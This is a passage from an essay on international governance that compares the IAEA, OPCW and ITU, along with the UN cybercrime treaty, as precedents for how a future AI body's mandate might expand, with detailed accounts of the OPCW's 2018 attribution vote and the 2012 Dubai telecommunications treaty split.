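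The Board later adopted the same reasoning in a non-binding resolution that called attacks on the electricity network supplying nuclear plants a direct threat to nuclear safety and security. Twenty members voted for it, and the United States, Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to Particle.news' *IAEA Board Censures Grid Strikes as Nuclear Safety Threat*. American diplomats considered the resolution unnecessary and unhelpful to peace.

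World Bank officials had similarly moved from lending to addressing corruption by following a problem's causes beyond their original subject. But the link to reactor safety is easier to check at Zaporizhzhia, where engineers can trace which substations feed a reactor and estimate how long its diesel generators would last. The argument doesn't cover an attack on a coal plant that supplies no reactor, however terrible its effects.

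The agency's wartime role has since spread to other conflicts. In March 2026 the IAEA (2026) responded to military strikes in the Middle East by preparing for possible radiological emergencies, which Grossi described as "in accordance with our mandate". In June the IAEA (2026) reported that a drone strike had damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, so the plant needed its backup diesel generators. Repeated practice is making wartime monitoring a regular task, although the agency still has no power to command armed forces.

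### Why the subject held

The agency's security staff now work on computer security, drones, forensics and the risks of AI in nuclear installations. They also lend radiation detectors for large public events, and in March 2025 they published an account of their help with the Africa Cup of Nations football tournament in Cameroon. The founders could hardly have expected these tasks, but all of them still concern nuclear or other radioactive material.

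The agency's security work also did not expand to military material, although the danger might have justified it. Military stockpiles contain 83 per cent of the world's weapon-usable nuclear material, according to the Exchange Monitor. Asked about this material, Juan Carlos Lentijo, then head of the agency's safety and security department, replied that the mandate covers peaceful uses. The Statute supports his answer, but nuclear-armed states also have an interest in keeping this limit and would not let international staff review how they guard their warheads. It is therefore hard to tell how much the Statute's wording would have achieved on its own.

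The agency's subject is also wider than its name suggests, because its Statute lets it promote every peaceful use of atomic energy. Its scientists use isotopes to track plastic in the sea and radiation to sterilise mosquitoes. In the 2026 budget, the secretariat seeks about €7.2 million from donors for work on animal diseases that can spread to people. A body with a similar mandate to promote the peaceful uses of AI could work in almost any field, since AI has some use in nearly all of them.

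A mandate limited to catastrophic risks would avoid this by leaving out promotion, but the body would have less to offer poorer members. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that both the IAEA and the OPCW offer help with peaceful technology to encourage states to take part.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear material gives the agency's subject a physical boundary. The Statute defines the most sensitive kind by isotope, naming plutonium-239, uranium-233 and enriched uranium. Inspectors can weigh and sample the material and compare the results with a plant's records. The Board may add other materials to the definition, but it has been cautious. In 1999, members discussed neptunium and americium, which could both in principle fuel a bomb, and settled on voluntary monitoring.

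Unlike nuclear material, an AI model can explain a chemical reaction, write a poem and criticise a government, and anyone who obtains it can copy it in minutes. Whether it is dangerous depends on what it can do, who uses it and what safeguards are in place. Two members could therefore agree on every technical fact about a model and still disagree about whether it falls within the body's mandate.

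*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) mentions proposals to monitor advanced chips much as the IAEA monitors uranium. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could count them and look for undeclared data centres. But highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, whereas a chip that helps to train a dangerous model can also run a hospital's records system or a newspaper's chatbot. A mandate defined by chips would have a clear limit, but it would be far too broad because it would cover most of the digital economy.

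At Zaporizhzhia, engineers could follow the power lines from the reactor and show where the nuclear risk ended. An AI body investigating an escaped model might move on to the developer's staff, then to the websites that influenced those staff, with no similar physical evidence of where its subject ended.

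## What does the chemical weapons body show?

Chemicals resemble AI models more than uranium does, because many deadly chemicals also have everyday uses. Waterworks use chlorine to kill germs, and armies have used it as a poison gas since 1915. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 and now with 193 members, bans chemical weapons but lets industry make and use chemicals for peaceful purposes. The OPCW, which carries out the treaty, has kept to the subject of chemical weapons. In 2018, however, its members voted to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks. Russia objected that the treaty gave it no such power.

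### A definition based on purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. Any such chemical is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The same rule covers the ingredients used to make it. The definition of a chemical weapon also includes shells and other devices designed to release toxic chemicals.

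The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as farming and medicine, protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that do not depend on toxicity, and law enforcement, including riot control. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that under this approach, called the general purpose criterion, even an item with peaceful uses counts as a weapon when someone uses it as one or intends to. A tank of chlorine at a waterworks is legal, but it becomes a chemical weapon if an army sets it aside to gas a village. Inspectors cannot see intentions, but the test of type and quantity lets them check whether a stock fits a permitted purpose. A laboratory with a few grams of nerve agent may be testing antidotes, but a tonne is far more than that work requires.

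The chemical weapons ban is narrow because the harm has to come from a chemical's toxicity. An ordinary bomb falls outside the definition however many people it kills. But the definition covers new chemicals as soon as someone makes them. If an AI system designed a new nerve agent, anyone who made it as a weapon would already be breaking the ban.

Inspectors cannot watch every chemical, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which mainly determine what members must declare and what inspectors check. Sarin and VX, two nerve agents with almost no peaceful use, are on the strictest list. Chlorine is on none of them, but using it to gas people still breaches the treaty. Under the treaty's wording, reproduced in OPCW (2019), the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons".

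This division mattered in March 2018, when someone in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent not then on the schedules. The ban on chemical weapons already covered it, but the rules for declaring and inspecting listed chemicals did not. That October, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding such agents to the strictest list, and Russia sent five proposals of its own in November, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a review of the year for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. New controls took effect on 7 June 2020, Britain's ambassador told the OPCW's council (Wilson, 2020, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Peter Wilson*).

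Members could update the list in under two years because the treaty has a simpler procedure for this than for amendments. Under Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's director-general evaluates a proposed change, and the council then recommends whether to adopt it. If the council recommends adoption and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member does object, the conference of all members decides, so one government can delay a change but cannot block it.

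A purpose test would work less well for AI. It could cover a person who trains a model on toxicology data to make weapons. But a model, unlike a chemical stockpile, has no quantity that would reveal its owner's purpose, and the same copy can help both a pharmacist and someone planning a poisoning. The test would help even less with loss of control, because a developer can lose control of a system without intending any harm.

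### How the question of blame reached the OPCW

In 2014 the OPCW's director-general set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reports of chemical attacks in Syria's civil war. The mission could establish whether an attack had taken place but had no mandate to identify the attacker. The UN Security Council gave that task to a joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2015. The joint investigators held the Syrian government responsible in four cases and the Islamic State group in two (Meier 2018, *Chemical Weapons Attacks*).

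Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint investigation's mandate in November 2017. The head of its OPCW delegation later gave the reasons in *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (Kalamanov, 2018). He complained that the investigators had worked without visiting the sites, ignored the rules for handling evidence and trusted opposition accounts. He also blamed Western governments for blocking a rival proposal from Russia, China and Bolivia that would have continued the investigation on different terms. The fact-finding mission continued to confirm attacks, but no international body had the job of publicly identifying the attackers.

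Britain and ten other countries asked for a special session of the OPCW's conference. Such a session requires the support of a third of the members. *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that more than 64 countries approved the request. Delegations from 152 states met in The Hague on 26 and 27 June 2018.

OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) records strong opposition to the British draft. Even the agenda went to a vote, passing by 98 to 9. Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the draft, and no amendment won more than 23 votes. Members then adopted the draft by 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions. India and South Africa joined Russia, China, Iran and Syria in voting against it. Members normally decided by consensus, and Meier writes that they had never before made such a radical change to the OPCW's procedures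 by majority vote.

*Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, which the OPCW adopted in 2018, has one part for Syria and another for all members. On Syria, it requires the secretariat to identify the perpetrators by "identifying and reporting on all information potentially relevant to the origin" of the weapons. This covers only attacks that the fact-finding mission found took place or likely took place, and on which the joint investigation had not already reported. The secretariat must send its reports to the OPCW's council and the UN Secretary-General.

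The general part of the decision allows any member investigating a possible chemical attack on its territory to ask the director-general for experts to help identify those responsible. It also affirms that whenever a chemical attack occurs on a member's territory, the "perpetrators, organisers, sponsors or otherwise involved should be identified". The crisis in Syria prompted the decision, but the new function could extend to attacks on any member's territory.

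### Did the new power need an amendment?

Johnson (2018), then Britain's foreign secretary, argued in *Foreign Secretary's speech at the OPCW Special Conference of the States Parties* that naming the attacker was "clearly part of the OPCW's technical remit" and needed no change to the treaty. The OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, agreed that nothing in the convention ruled it out.

The decision's preamble shows which provisions its supporters relied on. Under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the conference may decide any matter within the treaty's scope and must act to promote the treaty's "object and purpose". The secretariat carries out the functions the treaty gives it and any that the conference or the council delegates to it. An annex on inspections also helps the British case because, as Meier points out, inspectors investigating an alleged attack could already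 report information "that might serve to identify the origin of any chemical weapons used". The 2018 decision uses similar words, which made the new task look like an extension of an old one.

Kalamanov disagreed with almost all of this. He called the OPCW a strictly technical organisation and said that the British plan would turn it into a "quasi-prosecutory, police, and medical forensics agency". He argued that governments had not agreed to such a body when they joined, so they would have to amend the treaty to create one. He also argued that only international courts and the Security Council could identify and punish a guilty state. After the vote, in a second *Statement by Mr G.V. Kalamanov* (2018), he called the decision illegitimate and "a very dangerous precedent".

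Russia's choice of forum suited it, because it has a veto in the Security Council and none in the OPCW. But other governments also had concerns about the process. Ecuador, which voted neither for nor against the draft, thought that anything that might amount to an amendment should require consensus. India's ambassador objected that the proposal would give the director-general "unprecedented and unchecked powers", according to Synergia Foundation's *OPCW*.

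*The Attribution Decision Adopted by the OPCW's Conference of States Parties* (Orakhelashvili, 2020) makes a detailed legal argument against the decision. Orakhelashvili begins with the International Court of Justice's 1996 finding that a vote could not give the WHO a power it lacked. He argues that inspectors verify what weapons a state possesses, while assigning blame concerns how a state behaved in a particular conflict. He also argues that the treaty gives the secretariat a modest, supporting role and sends doubts about compliance to the council. In his view, the conference might have set up its own investigators, but it could not give the task to the secretariat.

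Orakhelashvili rejects the decision but concedes two points that weaken Russia's case. He accepts that naming the culprit isn't in itself enforcement, so the Security Council has no monopoly on it, and that the treaty describes the organisation's tasks broadly enough that attribution may not be inherently excluded. His distinction between possession and behaviour is less convincing, because the annex already provided for investigations of alleged use. His argument about the staff is stronger, although the treaty lets the conference delegate functions to the secretariat, and the investigators' reports still go to the council. Britain therefore seems to have had the better legal case, though not an overwhelming one, and no court has ruled on it.

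The choice of procedure decided the result, as the voting rules show.

| Procedure | What it requires | Can one member block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment to the treaty | Votes from a majority of all members and none against, then ratification by every member that voted for it | Yes |
| Change to the schedules | No objection within 90 days of the council's recommendation; otherwise two-thirds of those voting | No |
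| Decision on a matter of substance | Consensus if possible; otherwise, after a 24-hour delay, two-thirds of those voting | No |

Because abstentions do not count as votes, the British draft passed comfortably as a decision. It would have failed as an amendment, which either Russia or Syria could have blocked alone. By treating the draft as an ordinary decision, the majority also settled the dispute over whether it needed an amendment. The OPCW's amendment rule is even harder to satisfy than the IAEA's. There is also better evidence that the OPCW's rule led members to expand the body's powers by other means, because supporters of the new power had no realistic hope of winning an amendment.

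### The fight moves to the budget

The IAEA's security work relied mainly on donors, but the new investigations drew part of their money from the regular budget, to which all members must contribute. This gave opponents of the June decision a second chance to stop it that autumn.

The 41-member council needs the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 28, to adopt anything of substance. McLeish reports that the budget fell one vote short, with 27 in favour, five against and eight abstentions. It then went to the full conference in November, where the two-thirds is calculated only from the members that vote for or against.

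At the same conference, Russia and China also proposed a working group, open to all members, to review the plans for carrying out the June decision. Supporters of the new investigators saw this as an attempt to delay or weaken them. The proposal failed by 82 votes to 30, with 31 abstentions. Three budget amendments from Russia and Iran also failed, and the budget passed by 99 to 27, with 18 abstentions. According to Gulf Times, it was the first time the OPCW had voted on a budget.

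The sums were small. The newspaper put the total budget at just under €70 million, of which €2 million to €2.5 million would help fund a team of ten specialists. According to figures Orakhelashvili cites, voluntary contributions were to provide about €1.3 million more in 2019. Britain had also pledged £1 million for several purposes, including work on attributing attacks.

Kazakhstan's ambassador predicted that the OPCW would be "left in shambles", but the immediate damage was smaller. At the review conference later that month, held about every five years to examine the treaty, members could not agree on a final report. France presented a declaration supported by 57 states, and Russia presented a rival one supported by 26. Russia stayed in the organisation, but the members' habit of deciding by consensus had weakened.

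### What the investigators found

In its first report, published in April 2020, the new Investigation and Identification Team found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on the village of Lataminah in March 2017, according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020), a news agency report. In later reports, the team blamed the same air force for chlorine attacks on Saraqib and Douma in 2018, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack on the town of Marea in 2015. The team therefore did not blame only the government that Western states opposed.

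The 2018 decision about who could investigate led to penalties within three years, because once the OPCW had named a member state as the attacker, other members could use powers the treaty had always contained. In July 2020 the council condemned Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, as Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports. In April 2021 the full conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* notes that members had never used the treaty's provision on sanctions before. In November 2023 they approved further measures on Syria and on compliance elsewhere, which OPCW (2023) describes as building on the 2018 decision.

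### How far the subject moved

None of this took the OPCW beyond chemical weapons, but a 2021 decision changed what counts as one by restricting the use of chemicals for law enforcement. The treaty bans chemicals that cause even temporary incapacitation but makes an exception for law enforcement, and governments disagreed about whether this allowed police to spray drugs that act on the brain. The issue went back to 2002, when Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen fighters were holding hundreds of hostages, more than 120 of whom died.

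According to The Trench's *OPCW*, members voted in 2021 for an understanding that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system does not count as law enforcement under the treaty. The vote did not change the treaty's text, and tear gas remained legal for riot control. But it is now harder for a government to use the law enforcement exception to justify a gas like the one used in Moscow, so the understanding in effect widened the ban. Interpol's members had reinterpreted their ban on political activity in a similar way. An AI treaty with an exception for policing or national security would leave room for similar disputes.

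The OPCW has also begun to examine AI, through its advisers. In October 2024 an OPCW official, Hong Li, warned that large language models might make it easier for terrorists or rogue states to find instructions for chemical weapons, C4ISRNET reported. The organisation had created a temporary working group to assess how AI affects the threat from chemical weapons and how the OPCW could use AI itself. The group was to start work in 2025 and run for two years.

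The group did not need a new mandate, because the convention tells members to keep up with relevant science and lets the director-general set up temporary groups of experts, whose recommendations do not bind governments. The group also does not turn the OPCW into an AI regulator. An AI model is not a toxic chemical or a device for releasing one, so the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon gives inspectors no obvious right to test a chatbot. A new AI body that dealt with weapons uplift would fill that gap, though both bodies would then have an interest in any model that gave advice on nerve agents.

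### Did naming attackers strengthen the ban?

Supporters of the 2018 decision can reply that a treaty needs this kind of expansion, because a ban means little if everyone knows that a government has gassed a town and no official body will say so. Speaking for Britain, Duncan (2018) argued in *Statement by the Right Honourable Sir Alan Duncan* that identifying attackers was meant to restore the taboo on chemical weapons and did not mean taking sides between great powers. According to Cannock, in *International Justice Trends in Microcosm at the OPCW*, Amnesty International also welcomed the new mechanism. Meier thought the OPCW was the best-qualified body for the task because nearly half of its 450 staff worked on verification and it could call on a network of certified laboratories.

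The argument that naming attackers deters them is weaker. In its 2016 reports, the joint investigation blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks. It later held Syria responsible for the April 2017 sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun, so publicity had evidently not been enough to stop the attacks. The Security Council could have imposed penalties on Syria, but Russia could veto them. Meier also warned that the new task would draw the staff further into political conflict. They were already involved in such conflict, since Dutch intelligence had caught Russian officers preparing to hack the OPCW's network in April 2018, two months before the vote.

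Recent discoveries in Syria support the investigators' credibility. According to the 2018 decision, Syria's attacks showed that it had not declared all its weapons. In 2026, after the fall of President Bashar al-Assad's government, inspectors found undeclared munitions in Syria, including rockets of the type used in the 2013 Ghouta attack (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September, Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, praised the country's cooperation, according to Syria's state news agency (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

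But inspectors gained this access because the government changed, and there is little sign that the earlier reports contributed to that change. The investigations did more to establish who was responsible for the attacks, which gave members grounds to penalise Syria and may help prosecutors now. This makes the ban more effective than it would be if attackers were never officially identified.

A government that accepts all of this might still worry about joining an AI body. A clear definition kept the OPCW to chemical weapons, but the treaty's broad language about its purpose let a two-thirds majority that included the United States give it a new function in 2018, over the opposition of Russia and China. Under similar voting rules, members of an AI body created only to establish whether a model had escaped could vote to have it also name the laboratory at fault, even if the United States or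 China objected.

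## Why did the 2012 telecommunications treaty split over internet content?

In 2012 the United States and its allies were on the losing side at a conference in Dubai, as Russia and China would be in the OPCW's 2018 vote on its powers. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, had convened the conference, which revised a treaty on international telephone and data services. American diplomats argued throughout that the treaty should leave online content alone, and they secured an exclusion in Article 1: "These Regulations do not address the content-related aspects of telecommunications." The United States and 54 other countries still refused to sign.

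### A treaty written for telephone monopolies

Governments had last negotiated the International Telecommunication Regulations in Melbourne in 1988, when they merged separate treaties on telegraphs and telephones. Most countries then had a single carrier, usually state-owned, and most traffic was voice. The regulations set out general principles for connecting these carriers' networks and dividing the revenue between them.

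Pepper and Sharp, who both worked for the network equipment company Cisco, explain that the country where an international call began paid the country where it ended, at a rate the two had agreed. People in rich countries made more calls to poor countries than they received from them, and the rate was often far above cost, so the payments subsidized poor countries in hard currency.

By 2012 much of that income had gone, because the American regulator left the payment system in 1997, many other countries followed, and callers moved to the internet. Internet traffic crossed borders largely under a clause of the 1988 treaty that let operators make "special arrangements" outside its rules. Some governments cared a great deal about what their citizens read online, but even a government that did not had a financial reason to want internet companies inside the treaty if its telephone company had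 lost its foreign income.

Delegates from 151 countries met from 3 to 14 December 2012, according to ITU's *World Conference on International Telecommunications (Dubai, 2012)*. Hamadoun Touré, ITU's secretary-general, had promised that they would decide by consensus and that the conference would not be about governing the internet. He could not guarantee the second, because the conference had to consider whatever its members proposed.

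### Proposals to bring the internet in

Some members proposed to define "internet" in the treaty and recognise each state's right to regulate its "national segment". According to *WCIT-12*, a Lawfare guide to the conference by the American law professor Jack Goldsmith, Russia wanted governments to have "equal rights to manage the Internet", including its names, numbers and addresses. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private non-profit in California, coordinated those names, numbers and addresses under American oversight. A government that can withdraw a website's name can make the site very hard to find, though this isn't the same as controlling its content.

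At the end of the first week, Russia, China, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Bahrain, Iraq and Sudan announced a new draft that would have given states the right to manage the internet, including its addresses. According to Fierce Network's *U.S. refuses to sign WCIT-12 treaty*, Ambassador Terry Kramer, the head of the American delegation, complained that other governments had "continually filed out-of-scope proposals".

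Most of these ideas failed. The final treaty does not mention the internet, its addresses or cybersecurity. Negotiators also dropped a plan to make senders of internet traffic pay the networks that deliver it. They moved the remaining dispute over payments into a separate, nonbinding resolution, and operators remained free to make special arrangements.

### Security, spam and the sentence on content

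Two new articles caused more trouble. Several governments had asked for rules on information security, a term that in Russian and Chinese usage can cover harmful ideas as well as harmful code. Delegates adopted a narrower provision. Article 6 in ITU's *Final Acts of the World Conference on International Telecommunications* (2013) says states must try to ensure the "security and robustness" of networks and avoid technical harm to them.

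The other article concerns spam. Some African governments insisted on it, saying that junk email used up a large share of their expensive international bandwidth. A member of the British delegation later disputed this, putting all email at less than 5 per cent of internet traffic. The more serious objection was that a filter may have to read a message to decide whether it is junk, and a government that installs such filters can use them to search for other content. Under Article 7, states should "endeavour to take necessary measures" against "unsolicited bulk electronic communications". Delegates did not define this phrase, which the article uses instead of "spam".

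Delegates added the content clause to make the articles on security and spam acceptable. ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai*, the agency's own account of the last two days, says the clause helped break the deadlock over them. But the British delegate recalled that some countries had opposed even this clause, and that their opposition "completely killed any remains of trust" between the two sides. To Western delegates, governments that opposed a promise to leave content alone seemed to be planning to interfere with it.

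Pepper and Sharp doubted that anyone could carry out Article 7 without violating the clause. For example, a government that blocked an exile group's newsletter to 200,000 addresses could say that it acted under Article 7 because of the volume of the mailing, and never considered what the newsletter said. The ITU cannot enforce the regulations, so nobody in the agency could overrule that explanation.

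The clause also limits only "these Regulations", which rank below ITU's constitution. The constitution already lets a member stop private messages that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. The delegates' promise that the new treaty would add no content rules left that power in place.

### The resolution and the vote

After losing the argument over the treaty text, Russia proposed a non-binding resolution "to foster an enabling environment for the greater growth of the Internet". It instructs ITU's secretary-general to keep working for an active ITU role in the internet, as described in one paragraph of the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 UN document. That paragraph reserves public policy on the internet to governments and intergovernmental bodies. Several countries asked to add another paragraph from the Tunis Agenda, which recognised that existing arrangements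 had worked well, but the final resolution left it out.

The resolution passed in a disputed way, with the chairman taking what he called the temperature of the room instead of holding a formal vote. Milton Mueller, an American scholar who followed the talks online, still thought the resolution a clever bargain, because it gave ITU's supporters a vague success in a document that could do little damage. He wrote for the Internet Governance Project that by the afternoon of 13 December the delegations seemed close to consensus.

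That evening they discussed the preamble, which already included a sentence committing states to respect their human rights obligations. A group of African governments wanted to add a right for states themselves to have access to telecommunication services. The idea, which Pepper and Sharp trace to a proposal by Sudan and Cuba, was aimed at sanctions. American sanctions on Sudan had cut off both the government and ordinary Sudanese from services such as Google's. Opponents answered that human rights belong to people and that a telecommunications conference should not create new ones for governments.

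Touré and the chairman tried to talk the supporters out of it. Iran then called for a vote, the only official one of the conference, and the addition passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The chairman declared the treaty approved. The United States, Britain, Sweden and others announced in turn that they would not sign.

The next day 89 countries signed, most of them emerging economies, led by Russia, China, Brazil and the Arab states. The totals in different accounts can be reconciled. The 89 signatures and 55 refusals cover 144 of the 151 countries that attended. The other 7 must have lacked the right to sign, probably because they owed dues or their delegates lacked full credentials. Those 7 and the 42 of ITU's 193 members that did not attend make up the 49 that Pepper and Sharp list as absent or ineligible to sign.

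### What the United States objected to

US Ambassador Kramer gave five reasons for opposing the treaty. First, the 1988 text applied to recognised carriers, but the new one refers to "authorized operating agencies", which the United States feared could come to include internet providers, private networks and governments. Second, he objected to regulating spam. *US Ambassador Kramer's Remarks on the WCIT* records his view that junk email counts as content, so rules against it would lead to rules on other kinds of content. Third, he objected to any article on network security. Fourth, he opposed the attempt to put internet names and addresses under government control. *State Dept WCIT Briefing/ITR Signatories* (Corwin, 2012) quotes him as saying that only bodies open to companies and engineers could legitimately handle them.

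The last was the internet resolution, which Kramer called a "direct extension of scope", according to Next TV's *U.S. Can't Support New ITU Telecom Treaty*. When an ITU representative pointed out that the resolution was not part of the treaty, Kramer replied that separating the two made no difference. He was thinking about how other governments would use the documents together. Russia soon gave him some support in a declaration attached to its signature, which called the internet a new global telecommunication infrastructure and reserved the right to make public policy for it. On that reading, the telecommunications treaty would cover the internet even though it doesn't name it.

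Touré answered that the treaty contained no provisions on the internet and that its first article expressly excluded content. Both statements were true, but the Americans were worried about what the next conference would do with the text, and a clause in the 2012 treaty could not settle that.

None of Kramer's five reasons concerned states' right of access, so the United States might well have refused without the late vote. The vote seems to have mattered more to undecided governments. The British delegate wrote that the EU countries "came very close to signing" before it. Pepper and Sharp believe the new sentence did more than any other dispute to widen the split, partly because delegates had no time to consult their capitals. John Curran, who ran the North American registry of internet addresses, blamed the procedure. Governments had come on the understanding that they would not be outvoted,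 and the majority then outvoted them.

Mueller saw more irony than principle in the dispute. He pointed out that governments that advocated internet freedom were defending their right to cut off whole countries, while some of the world's worst censors were demanding universal access. He also ridiculed the idea that two vague articles amounted to a takeover of the internet.

### Were the fears exaggerated?

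Goldsmith had called the alarm "largely bunk" in the week before the conference opened. He argued that the United States could veto any text if delegates kept to consensus, and could decline to be bound if they voted. He also argued that any new wording would be vague and that the ITU could not impose it. China could filter the internet at home without a treaty, he reasoned, and no treaty would stop it from doing so.

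He conceded that the conference could matter in two smaller ways. A regulator who wanted more power at home could cite the treaty, and his example was a Mongolian official who wanted to charge Google for carrying its services. Like-minded governments could also use the meeting to form a bloc for later disputes. Both points fit what happened in Dubai, where the voting blocs were more striking than the treaty's text.

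Later evidence supports Goldsmith's view of the treaty's effects. Some members of an ITU review group surveyed operators in their region and found none that used the regulations, although post-Soviet states reported that operators in theirs did. Governments that censor have continued to do so under their own laws. But Goldsmith's reassurance depended on the ITU being weak. An AI body whose inspectors could enter laboratories or publicly name companies would have more effect than the telecommunications regulations have had, and a government outvoted there could not ignore the result as easily.

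### Two versions of one treaty

The 2012 text took effect on 1 January 2015 for the countries that had accepted it. The 1988 text still governs relations with those that have not, so two versions of the ITU treaty are in force.

The ITU has since set up three expert groups to consider what to do. They worked in 2017–18, 2019–22 and 2023–26. The third group's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records disagreement on almost everything, including whether having two versions of the treaty is a problem. Members suggested dropping the subject, waiting for consensus, convening a fourth group or holding another treaty conference, but they did not agree on any of these.

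Some members of the group wanted to add AI to the regulations, along with cybersecurity, spam and data protection. One participant, listed as Hill, submitted a paper called "Call for AI Red Lines" to the agency, which was founded to connect telegraph lines. Hill suggested that states ensure AI systems do not have "full autonomous control" of critical telecommunications infrastructure, which is close to a loss-of-control rule. The same paper also included general AI regulations, such as requiring developers to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

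An organisation of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities argued that the countries that wanted to revise the treaty should do so, since the others could keep the 1988 version. This would bind no country without its consent, but it would also make the 2012 split permanent.

### What ITU decided about AI in 2026

The dispute moved to Doha in November 2026, when ITU held its plenipotentiary conference, where members set its direction every four years. On 7 November a group of African countries proposed changing how ITU reviews the regulations, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other members wanted to end the review. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports open internet standards, opposed a new treaty conference because it could revive the 2012 split, according to its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary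 2026* (2026).

The outcome of the proposals on ITU's internet role is not public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that ITU's closing announcement did not explain how members had settled them, and that only authorised users may read the provisional final acts.

ITU members were more open about AI, and less divided. They agreed to prioritize secure AI systems that work together, international technical standards, and helping developing countries build skills (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*). *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) describes this as an expansion of ITU's AI work. Of the 179 countries that took part, 158 signed the final acts.

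ITU did not need a treaty amendment to take up AI. Its members adopted a resolution on AI in 2022, and its AI for Good summit has become one of the main annual meetings on the subject. In July 2026 the summit and a companion forum drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). The Internet Society says ITU has been expanding from telecommunications into information technology generally, and into more studies of the internet, since 1998. ITU's members have also passed resolutions on protecting children online and on the illicit use of communications technology. The 2012 exclusion clause does not restrict these resolutions because it applies only to the regulations.

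ITU's AI role is still mostly technical and voluntary. ITU can publish a standard for how AI manages a mobile network, but it does not test whether models can help people make dangerous pathogens, and the Doha priorities do not include such testing. This helps the founders of a catastrophic-risk body in one respect, because governments that want training in AI or AI standards can already ask a UN agency. But the new body would also work alongside an agency with nearly universal membership and a long record of taking on new subjects.

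### How content entered the cybercrime talks

Seven years after Dubai, many of the same governments began a second argument about content. In December 2019 the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian proposal to negotiate a cybercrime treaty. The United States and the EU countries opposed it because they already had the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 and feared that a UN treaty would make political speech a crime.

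The early proposals justified that fear. Russia's 2021 draft listed more than twenty offences, including extremism, incitement to subversive activity and the justification of Nazism. Jordan wanted to criminalise insults to religions or states, Egypt the spreading of strife and sedition, and China false information that could cause serious social disorder. These states were presenting stability goals as crime-fighting, and China's proposal would have put part of its domestic rules on online content into international law.

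The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote on 24 December 2024, kept almost none of this. Eight of its eleven articles on offences cover hacking, interception, damage to data and systems, the misuse of hacking tools, forgery, fraud and money laundering. The other three, on sexual abuse, require states to criminalise child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children, and the sharing of intimate images without consent. The treaty therefore kept a small amount of content control, on subjects where governments that disagree about political speech could agree.

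| Subject | Telecommunications regulations, 2012 | Cybercrime convention, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Political speech | No rule; content excluded in general terms | Proposed offences dropped |
| Sexual abuse material | No rule | Offences defined |
| Human rights | One sentence in the preamble | Binding articles |
| Adding subjects later | Another treaty conference | A protocol, once 60 states have joined |

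Western governments and human rights groups also pressed for safeguards. Article 6 rules out any interpretation of the convention that would permit the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression, conscience, opinion, religion and assembly. Article 24 subjects the new police powers to conditions such as proportionality, but leaves much of the detail to national law. A state may also refuse to help another if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

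At the negotiating committee's final session in August 2024, Iran asked for a vote on deleting the main human rights paragraph of Article 6. The committee rejected the deletion by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Russia, which had begun the process, complained that the text contained too many safeguards.

### Where the limit is weak

The convention's list of offences is short, but its rules on evidence cover many more crimes. States may help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", which means any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. A government that jails people for five years for insulting the president could therefore ask another government for a critic's emails. The second government may refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law, or on the grounds of political persecution, but a friendly government could choose to comply.

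This is why groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the treaty even after negotiators removed the speech offences. In the terms used for an AI body, negotiators had limited the list of crimes but then applied a broad function, evidence sharing, to a much longer list that each government writes for itself. Interpol's reviewers face a similar problem when a government describes a dissident as a tax evader.

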